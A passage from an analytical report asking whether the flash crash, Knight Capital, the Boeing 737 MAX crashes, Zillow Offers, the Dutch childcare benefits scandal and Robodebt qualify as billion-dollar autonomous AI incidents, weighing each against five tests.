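A speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-774* calls the crash a "$1 trillion, 15-minute or 21-minute loss". Figures like this measure quoted value, which is a stock's latest price multiplied by the number of its shares in existence. Only about $56 billion of shares were traded between 2:40 and 3:00, less than 6% of a trillion dollars, so most of the loss was a temporary fall in the value of shares that their owners did not trade.

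A hypothetical example shows the difference between quoted, transferred and net loss. A company has 100 million shares, priced at $50 each. An investor's automatic order sells 10,000 of them at $30, the highest bid at that moment, and a few minutes later the price is back at $50. The quoted loss is $2 billion, but temporary. The seller receives $200,000 less than the shares were worth before and after the drop, and the buyer gains that amount, so the transferred loss is $200,000 and the net loss is zero.

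Many real investors were in that seller's position on 6 May. Some had placed stop-loss orders, standing instructions to limit losses by selling if a share falls to a set price. In the crash, these orders led to sales near the bottom. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices than had their trades cancelled. According to Themis Trading's notes on one of her speeches, $2 billion of stop-loss orders were triggered within half an hour, with possible losses of $200 million, or 10%.

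Total transfers may have been much larger. If sellers between 2:40 and 3:00 received on average 2% less than the 2:40 price, about $1.1 billion moved from sellers to buyers. A 2% average is plausible because preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35% on the day at 2:40 and 8.58% at its low a few minutes later. The estimate is rough, because some trades took place above the 2:40 price and many firms both bought and sold, so part of their losses and gains cancelled out.

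The gross figure could therefore be above $1 billion, while the net figure is probably a tiny fraction of that. The net figure would include staff time and perhaps some cost to businesses that relied on the false prices. The crash also damaged confidence. According to the Themis notes, investors took money out of US share funds every week between the crash and Schapiro's speech. Those withdrawals were reactions to the crash, so any cost they had was a consequential loss.

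### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff concluded that the large sell order had set off the chain of events. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, disagreed. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was selling. It also described the sale as a genuine hedge by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio.

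The 9% figure is weak evidence for CME's case, because the algorithm was set to aim for 9% however few real buyers there were. A fairer comparison leaves out traders who were only passing contracts along. By the regulators' count, investors who were selling to change their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while those buying for the same reason bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of those 80,000. Without it, the two sides would have been roughly in balance, assuming that everyone else had behaved the same way. That is a big assumption in a market where traders react to one another within seconds, but the comparison supports the view that the crash would not have happened without the order.

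An obvious objection is that the algorithm's individual sales did not match every price movement, and that it sold more than half its contracts during the recovery. Berman replied that the order affected prices indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread through the futures market and then into shares.

Others blamed high-frequency traders. Andrei Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, and three co-authors studied E-Mini trading records and concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse. Berman reached a similar view about shares. The 17 high-frequency firms he examined accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume, about the same as on surrounding days, but they became net sellers as prices fell and, in his words, "did ride that wave down". Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, spread the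 blame more widely, writing in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had used software to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders think that many more people want to sell than really do. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His plea does not show that the crash would have been avoided without him, and he had used the same method on many other days when no crash followed. If his orders were decisive, the crash resulted partly from deliberate deception, which makes it an even poorer example of an autonomous incident.

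### Knight Capital's eighth server

After the flash crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight, whose trades made up about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to that rule when its software failed. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

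Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

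In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From then on, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg, without its counter, on the eighth.

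From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on the warning.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges for customer requests it had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for anyone to approve them one by one.

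Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening. Their monitoring tool showed it only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits that applied, and could not stop new orders. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

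When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

### How long until a billion

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, its losses would have reached $1 billion in another 53 minutes, well before noon.

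This calculation gives only a sense of scale, because the loss did not grow at a steady rate. Most of it depended on the price at which Knight could later close $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and the total loss was about 7% of their value. Positions twice as large might have cost more than twice as much to close. But the SEC found that the 45 minutes alone had caused Knight significant problems with its required capital, so trading partners might have cut the firm off before its losses reached $1 billion.

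As in the flash crash, much of the loss was a transfer to other traders. Knight's orders raised the prices of shares it was buying and lowered the prices of those it was selling, so the people trading with it got unusually good deals. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors trading in the same direction as Knight got worse prices, but their losses were also someone else's gains. The net loss across all traders was therefore less than $460 million, possibly far less, although Knight's owners bore the whole amount.

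Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was a consequential loss, but it was too small to affect whether the incident reached the billion-dollar threshold.

### Applying the five tests

| Test | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fails: the selling algorithm followed a fixed formula | Fails: the router followed fixed rules, one of them broken |
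| Autonomy | Doubtful: people chose the sale, its size and the formula, but not each order | Passes: nobody chose the trades or knew the old code could run |
| Event | Passes: one chain of events within about half an hour | Passes: one morning's orders started the faulty code |
| Loss | Fails: perhaps over $1 billion gross, but little net | Fails: about $460 million gross and less net |
| Cause | Disputed | Passes |

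The flash crash might conceivably have passed the system test because of the fast traders, some of whose programs may have used statistical models that learned from past prices. Such programs would count as AI systems. But the regulators' findings cover what the firms bought and sold, and do not show whether a model's output or a simple rule about how many contracts to hold determined those trades.

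Waddell & Reed's algorithm had less autonomy than the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The fund company chose what to sell and how much, leaving only the pace to the algorithm, which set it using a formula the company had picked. The manufacturer never chose to buy $1.3 billion of parts, and nobody at Knight wanted any of the excess trades.

The causes also differ. In the flash crash, human decisions to stop trading came between the sell order and the worst share prices. Firms that withdrew to avoid trading on false data were arguably containing the danger, but they still chose to withdraw, and other firms stayed in the market. Knight's staff also chose to attempt their disastrous repair, but they were responding to an emergency that the router had created, so the repair counts as part of the incident.

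### Learning systems and trading losses in 2025 and 2026

No public finding like the one on Knight appears to trace a large trading loss in 2025 or 2026 to a learning system or an AI agent. This is weak evidence that no such loss occurred. The SEC published its order on Knight more than 14 months after the event, so a similar investigation of a loss in late 2025 or 2026 might still be under way. Berman's colleagues spent about three months just gathering the share-trading data for the flash crash. For a learned model, investigators would also need to know which version was running and what information it received. Firms have commercial reasons to keep both secret, and one that lost money through a bad model could report a bad quarter without disclosing the cause.

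Even a well-documented case would have trouble passing the loss test, because most of a trading loss is a transfer. It would pass only if the trading also destroyed something, for example by making a clearing house fail and stopping other firms from doing business.

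## Flight-control software: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots were trying to raise them. Because the crashes destroyed the aircraft, their cost was not simply a transfer, as most of a trading loss is. The total cost was well over $1 billion. But the software followed fixed rules, and most of the known cost came from the 20-month worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX, not from the crashes themselves.

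### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 to save fuel. Their size and position made the aircraft's nose tend to rise during a sharp corkscrew turn at high speed. Passenger flights do not normally include such a turn, but without a correction the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, might have refused to certify the aircraft. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing admitted these facts in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which prosecutors put off prosecuting the company on a criminal fraud charge.

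In the original design, MCAS could activate only in that turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to 20%, so MCAS could activate at almost any flying speed, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. This meant it could push the nose down when the plane was close to the ground and pilots had the least time to recover.

The version in service when the aircraft crashed worked as follows:

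1. A sensor on the outside of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.
2. If the reading was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, MCAS tilted the tail to lower the nose, for up to about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop this and tilt the tail back with electric switches on the control wheel.
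4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again if the reading was still high.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) puts the tail's rate of movement at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation moved it by about 2.4 degrees.

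### What Boeing told the regulator and pilots

One group at the FAA decided whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another decided how much extra training pilots of earlier 737s would need. Boeing told the safety group, but not the training group, about the wider speed range. It wanted the training group to require only a few hours of training on a tablet, because simulator sessions would have cost airlines far more and made the aircraft harder to sell.

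In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX found in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed, and wrote to a colleague that it was "running rampant in the sim on me". According to the Justice Department's agreement, the two men deliberately hid this from the training group. The chief technical pilot also asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft, saying that the system worked only outside normal flying conditions. The group agreed, and airlines' pilot manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS.

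### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* describes flight-recorder data that show the pilots struggling for control while an automatic system kept pushing the nose down.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, traced the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only one supplying MCAS. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after the faulty sensor was installed. That crew landed safely but recorded the defect incompletely, and nobody repaired it. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the committee also found that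 Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs.

The investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to the summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they concluded that Boeing set off a chain of events that would not have ended in a crash without the other factors. The safe landing the day before supports this, since it shows that a crew could survive a bad sensor. But both that crew and the one that crashed had to work out the problem without knowing that MCAS existed.

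### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and worked with Boeing on changes to MCAS, but airlines continued to fly the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Seconds later the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The captain's control column began to shake, the standard stall warning.

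The crew engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive, but the autopilot disconnected itself after 32 seconds. By then the crew had begun to retract the flaps, as pilots do on every climb. MCAS activated four seconds later, when the flaps were fully up. The times below are from the Ethiopian report and count from this activation.

| Minutes and seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds; the captain pulls back with a force of about 90 pounds |
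| 0:22 | MCAS activates again; the pilots' electric switches stop it after seven seconds |
| 0:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew cut off electric control of the tail |
| 0:43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the tail does not move |
| 1:47 | The first officer offers to move the tail by hand, tries, and reports that it is not working |
| 3:11 | The crew restore electric control |
| 3:21 | MCAS activates for the last time and lowers the nose for five seconds |
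| 3:44 | The flight recorders stop |

The crew found the right switches within 38 seconds, but by then MCAS had tilted the tail so far that they had to pull with 80 to 110 pounds of force for more than two minutes to hold the nose up. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, which made the tail harder to move by hand. The crew probably restored electric control so they could raise the nose with their switches, but this also allowed MCAS to move the tail again. Within seconds the aircraft was in a dive steeper than 40 degrees, and everyone on board died in the crash.

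Over the whole flight, MCAS moved the tail for only about 21 seconds.

### The dispute over the second crash

Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had sent comments on a draft, but Ethiopia left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2022) then took the unusual step of publishing them itself. France's investigators also published separate comments.

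John Lauber, a former member of the US board, complained that the Ethiopian report did not properly explore why the crew "failed to take meaningful action" (quoted in AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*). His criticism is only partly fair, because cutting off electric control was meaningful action and stopped MCAS from moving the tail. But the crew left the engines at high power and later restored electric control, and an investigation should explain both decisions.

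The argument matters less for the cause test than it might seem. The pilots were responding to an emergency that MCAS had created, so their mistakes do not break the causal chain from the software to the crash. Knight Capital's staff were in the same position when their attempted repair made things worse. Boeing's decisions about design and disclosure do not break the chain either, because they came before the software acted, but they do matter when dividing responsibility for the loss between the system and people.

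### What the crashes and the grounding cost

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay $2.51 billion. Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* reports that Boeing took an accounting charge of $743.6 million for it. That equals the penalty plus the money for victims' families, which suggests that Boeing had already set aside the compensation for airlines. Payments Boeing had already made to airlines also counted towards the settlement, so adding the full $2.51 billion to its earlier costs would count some of the money twice.

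In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, according to FLYING's *Boeing to Plead Guilty in DOJ 737 Max Crash Cases*. Under a new deal in May 2025, the department would instead drop the charge, and Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families, according to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. Boeing would also hire its own compliance consultant, whereas the plea deal had called for an independent monitor, as Durkin Richer explains in *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. Many of the families objected, and two senators had urged the department not to let Boeing avoid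 prosecution, as OPB (2025) reported.

| Cost | Amount | Direct loss from a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Two destroyed aircraft | $300 million at most, allowing a generous $150 million each | Yes, half for each crash |
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1.77 billion | No, it depends on the decision to ground the fleet |
| Payments to families, 2021 | $500 million | No, the threshold does not put a price on deaths |
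| Further payments to families, 2025 deal | $445 million | No, for the same reason |
| Criminal penalty, 2021 | $243.6 million | No, it is a fine |

Prosecutors set the penalty equal to Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the penalty does not measure damage. The table omits what Boeing spent building and storing aircraft it could not deliver, so the grounding cost more than the $1.77 billion shown.

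In the agreement, the airlines' "direct pecuniary harm" means losses that came directly from the grounding, not from the software's action. The grounding fits better as a consequential loss than as containment, though there is a case for containment. Flight 302 had already crashed when regulators acted, and the third crash they were preventing would have needed another faulty sensor.

Someone who disagrees would still have to treat more than 11 months of the 20-month grounding as an emergency for the airlines' losses to reach $1 billion, assuming those losses built up evenly at about $89 million a month. Adding Boeing's costs would shorten that period, but much of the later delay was the time Boeing and regulators needed to redesign and recertify the aircraft.

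### Whether the 737 MAX is a precedent

The case passes the autonomy test more clearly than either trading case, because no person chose the nose-down movements and both crews fought them. Each crash also passes the event test on its own. But their losses cannot be added together, because a different faulty sensor triggered each crash and the design they shared was a standing defect. Neither crash caused close to $1 billion in direct losses. MCAS also fails the system test, because it applied written conditions to a sensor reading without inferring anything.

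The best argument for treating the 737 MAX as a precedent is that whether its software met the system test made no difference to the crews. They faced an automatic system that acted on false information, resumed after they overrode it, and left them seconds to understand behavior nobody had explained to them. A learned model could have done the same. The financial losses also grew in a way that could easily recur with AI. Every 737 MAX carried the same software, so two crashes grounded the whole fleet, which cost many times more than the lost aircraft. If thousands of companies used the same AI agent and it caused one serious accident, they might all have to switch it off at once.

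However, people at Boeing could have known beforehand what MCAS would do with a bad reading, because the company had written its rules. Boeing's chief technical pilot saw the software operate at low speed almost two years before the first crash, and he concealed it. After the crashes, Boeing changed the rules so that both sensors must agree before MCAS activates, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Engineers might not be able to correct a learned model so directly.

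The argument against counting the 737 MAX as a billion-dollar autonomous AI incident that has already happened is stronger. The case shows that people can write a dangerous rule and hide it, which is a different failure from a system taking a harmful action that nobody programmed. It is a better precedent for what happens after an accident, when everyone using the same software has to stop using it.

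## Pricing and benefits systems: Zillow, the Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt

An automated system can also lose a lot of money slowly, through thousands of small decisions. In 2021 the American property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after paying too much for thousands of homes. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents, some of whom a self-learning model had selected for checks. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used a faulty formula to demand welfare repayments from more than 400,000 people.

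Zillow and the Dutch tax authority both used software that learned from data, so their cases pass the system test that the flash crash, Knight Capital and the 737 MAX failed. But neither case meets the working definition, mainly because people made many of the costly decisions and the losses did not come from a single event.

### How Zillow set its offers

Zillow runs property websites, where it publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home is worth. In April 2018 it began buying homes itself through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid cash, made repairs and tried to resell quickly. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling in a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders, sets out how the company arrived at a price:

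1. A homeowner looked up the Zestimate and asked Zillow for an offer.
2. A pricing expert visited and adjusted the estimate.
3. Computer models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.
4. Zillow settled on an estimated value and made an initial offer.

In February 2021 Zillow removed the expert from this process in some areas and used the Zestimate as the initial offer. In June it released a new Zestimate based on a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the new version's median error as 2.65% for homes already listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes.

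Those errors were large compared with Zillow's target profit. An executive told investors that the company wanted to make or lose no more than 2% on each home. On a $400,000 home, 2% is $8,000 and 7.26% is about $29,000. The experts presumably caught some errors, but the rest would not have cancelled out, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. A buyer whose estimates are right on average can therefore still overpay for the homes it buys.

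### What Zillow lost

On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, according to its annual report. Restructuring, mostly redundancy costs, added $72.2 million.

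Zillow Group (2022) reported pre-tax losses of $881.5 million for 2021 and $320.3 million for 2020 in the division that included Zillow Offers. These losses exceed $1 billion only when the two years are combined, and they include salaries, interest and other costs that Zillow would have paid even if its prices had been perfect.

Zillow's write-downs overstate the direct loss because most of the excess it paid for houses was a transfer to the sellers. The net loss is what Zillow spent without producing anything of value, such as part of the $62.3 million it paid in 2021 to hold homes while they were on sale.

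### Did the model or the managers set the price?

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the closure on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". But shareholders suing the company allege that in early 2021 the model's offers were too low to win enough homes, and that managers responded with Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitors. The project added "overlays", systematic increases to the prices produced by the algorithm and the company's analysts. According to the allegations summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, offers rose by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021.

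In 2026 Zillow asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case and attached a 2024 ruling to its petition (Zillow Group, 2026). In that ruling, the judge recounted the allegation that overlays of up to 7% had helped Zillow more than double its purchases in one quarter. Zillow had publicly credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. The complaint published by KTMC (2026), a law firm, also alleges that employees repeatedly raised concerns inside the company.

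None of this has been proved. In 2022 the judge had to assume the allegations were true when deciding whether the case could go ahead. In September 2025 an appeals court ruled only that the shareholders could sue as a group. A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

If the allegations are true, the overlays could explain much of the loss. According to the complaint, Zillow admitted overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to lose up to $569 million on them, or about $32,000 each. It also planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000. At that price, an overlay of 4% to 8% would add $16,000 to $32,000 per home, or between half and all of the average loss. Zillow would also have bought fewer homes without the overlays.

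This estimate is rough, partly because Zillow bought some of the homes after August. It also doesn't rule out that the managers were right about the model. If the Zestimate was lagging behind a fast-rising market, the overlays corrected that error, and Zillow lost money because its forecasts of later prices were also wrong.

The distinction matters for both the system and autonomy tests. If the forecasts were wrong, a learned model caused the overpayment. If the overlays were the problem, people wrote the harmful rule and added it to a reasonable estimate. The people who set overlays didn't have to look at particular houses, so they weren't approving each purchase. But the harm came from the extra few percent, which the shareholders say the managers chose to add.

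### What the Dutch model scored

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. Its benefits office pays parents in advance and settles the final amount later. From April 2013 to November 2019 the office, then part of the tax authority, used a model to select applications for childcare and rent benefits for staff to check by hand. The Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked.

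Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect. It looked for statistical links between errors and indicators such as income, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. If parents who lived far from their childcare made more errors, the model might set a cut-off at 10 kilometres and raise the score of anyone beyond it. Staff later retrained it on new examples, including applications the model had selected and others chosen at random.

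Each month the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff normally checked every application above 0.8 and then worked down the list as far as staffing allowed.

Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office had dropped the indicator for childcare in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The government acknowledged in a Ministry of Finance letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without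 Dutch nationality.

### What caseworkers did with the selected applications

The only automatic effect of selection was to delay a new benefit, or an increase in an existing one, until a caseworker had looked at the application. New applicants could wait from one to several months.

After that, people made the decisions. Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something seemed wrong, and decided what the applicant was entitled to.

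Until late 2019 the office applied the law so strictly that a caseworker could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing, or because the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. For example, a parent with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,000 in benefit and pay €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. That parent could have to return the whole €10,000 for being €200 short. The office also lost documents that parents had sent in, and sometimes cut benefits because the papers were missing from its files.

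These strict reviews also produced the model's training data. Caseworkers had found more errors in applications from parents who paid only a small contribution of their own, so the model often gave high scores to these parents, whose families the rules would hurt most.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It blamed the tax authority, but also ministers, the lawmakers who wrote the rules and the administrative courts that upheld them. The government resigned the following month.

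Many families came under suspicion without being selected by the model. A team set up in 2013 to find organised fraud often investigated childcare agencies, and all of an agency's customers could come under scrutiny together. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations did not use the model. Four months later it admitted that staff who assessed reports of fraud had been given the risk scores, and it ordered an outside inquiry into how widely the scores had spread.

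### What the Dutch scandal cost

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, however much they had lost. It has recognised more than 35,000, so these minimum payments alone exceed €1 billion. Further compensation, debt relief and the cost of running the programme bring the total to several billion euros.

The scandal's cost is therefore above a billion dollars, but most of this money is not direct loss. Benefits wrongly reclaimed from parents were a transfer to the state, and compensation is a transfer back. A flat payment is also a poor measure of what a particular family lost. Some families lost their homes and jobs because of the debts, which is harm beyond the transfers, but its size cannot be worked out from the compensation total.

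The part of the loss that the model caused without human approval was much smaller. Between 2014 and 2019, staff checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, counting both childcare and rent benefits. The automatic delays alone would have caused $1 billion of loss only if each of those people had lost about $12,700 from waiting. That is implausible, because applicants whose claims were in order received the money later.

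The case may also fail the cause test. The number of applications checked each month depended on staffing, so without the model, caseworkers would have checked other applications under the same rules. They might have found fewer errors, but they would still have demanded large sums for small ones. The model mostly determined which families suffered, since the rules set the amounts they had to repay.

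### Robodebt's averaging

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, Robodebt compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further details, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

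In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight and would entitle her to only A$50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

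Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt left recipients to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not, the system could issue the debt without anyone checking it.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal reached the same conclusion in individual cases, but the government kept using the method until November 2019.

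By then the Australian government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million. In a settlement reached in November 2020 and approved by a court the following June, it agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay an additional A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a second claim. The refunds and the two payments total about A$1.34 billion, or somewhat more than US$900 million at the exchange rates of the time.

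Nearly all of that is money that moved from recipients to the government and back. Unpaid debts were never realised losses, although they caused distress. Robodebt fails the system test in any case, because dividing annual income by the number of fortnights is a fixed rule.

### The five tests

| Test | Zillow Offers | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Passes if wrong model estimates caused the loss; fails if the overlays did | Passes: the model learned from past applications | Fails: a fixed formula |
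| Autonomy | Doubtful: managers allegedly raised offers across the board | Fails, except for delayed payments | Doubtful: often nobody checked a debt, but officials chose the formula |
| Event | Fails: thousands of purchases over several months | Fails: monthly selections over more than six years | Fails: separate debts over about four years |
| Loss | Fails: $407.9 million of write-downs, largely transfers | Above $1 billion gross; net direct loss unclear | Fails: about US$900 million repaid or paid in compensation, nearly all transfers |
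| Cause | Disputed | Fails: caseworkers and strict rules explain most of the loss | Passes: averaging produced the false debts |

### When repeated errors form one incident

One faulty system used thousands of times could reasonably be counted as one incident. A single design produced all of Robodebt's false debts, and removing it stopped them. The public knows each scandal by one name and treats it as one event, and the OECD and the EU's rules for banks sometimes count repeated failures together. Since the working definition treats all of Knight Capital's unwanted trades as one event, a critic could fairly ask why 79,000 benefit checks should be different.

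One morning's orders set off all of Knight's bad trades, but the Dutch cases had no common trigger. If the office had skipped the model's selection in March 2016, the families the model selected in April would still have been in trouble. The selections have only the model in common, and a standing defect does not count as a trigger.

A monthly run of the Dutch model is a better candidate for one event, because each run selected people in a single scheduled batch. But the model selected only about 1,100 people in an average month, so each would have had to lose roughly $900,000 for one run to cause $1 billion of loss. Robodebt could similarly be divided by year, but its demands averaged only about A$400 million a year, including those nobody paid.

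The Dutch office also kept using its model until 2019 despite warnings. A deputy ombudsman questioned the Dutch nationality indicator in 2013, and the national ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017. A reasonable rule would end an event once the people in charge know about the error and have had time to stop the system. However, an organisation could then keep an event open by ignoring complaints. Ending the event once the organisation should have known about the error would solve that problem, but would bring back the arguments about negligence that make some forecasting questions hard to settle.

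Software updates are the hardest case. If a new version of the Zestimate had overvalued homes from the day Zillow released it, the release would be a specific trigger, and every purchase until someone noticed could count as one event. This is the best argument for treating Zillow's losses as a single incident, but it does not fit the shareholders' account, in which the model's prices were too low. The write-downs would also still have been less than half the threshold.

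Even without the event test, none of these three cases would count as a billion-dollar autonomous incident, because each fails to qualify for other reasons. Dropping the test could matter for a learned model that refused valid insurance claims for years without human review, leaving patients untreated and too ill to work. Under the event test, such a model could cause $5 billion in losses without causing a billion-dollar incident, so any estimate of the total harm from AI would have to count those losses separately.

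## Self-driving cars: Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. The crash meets both the system and autonomy tests, which none of the trading, aircraft, pricing or benefits cases clearly did. But its direct loss was far below $1 billion. Cruise also lost its permit, and GM later gave up on robotaxis after more than $10 billion of operating losses.

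A 2019 Tesla crash in Florida is a less clear example of autonomy. The car's Autopilot was on, but the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and a jury divided the fault between him and Tesla.

### How the Cruise car hit the pedestrian

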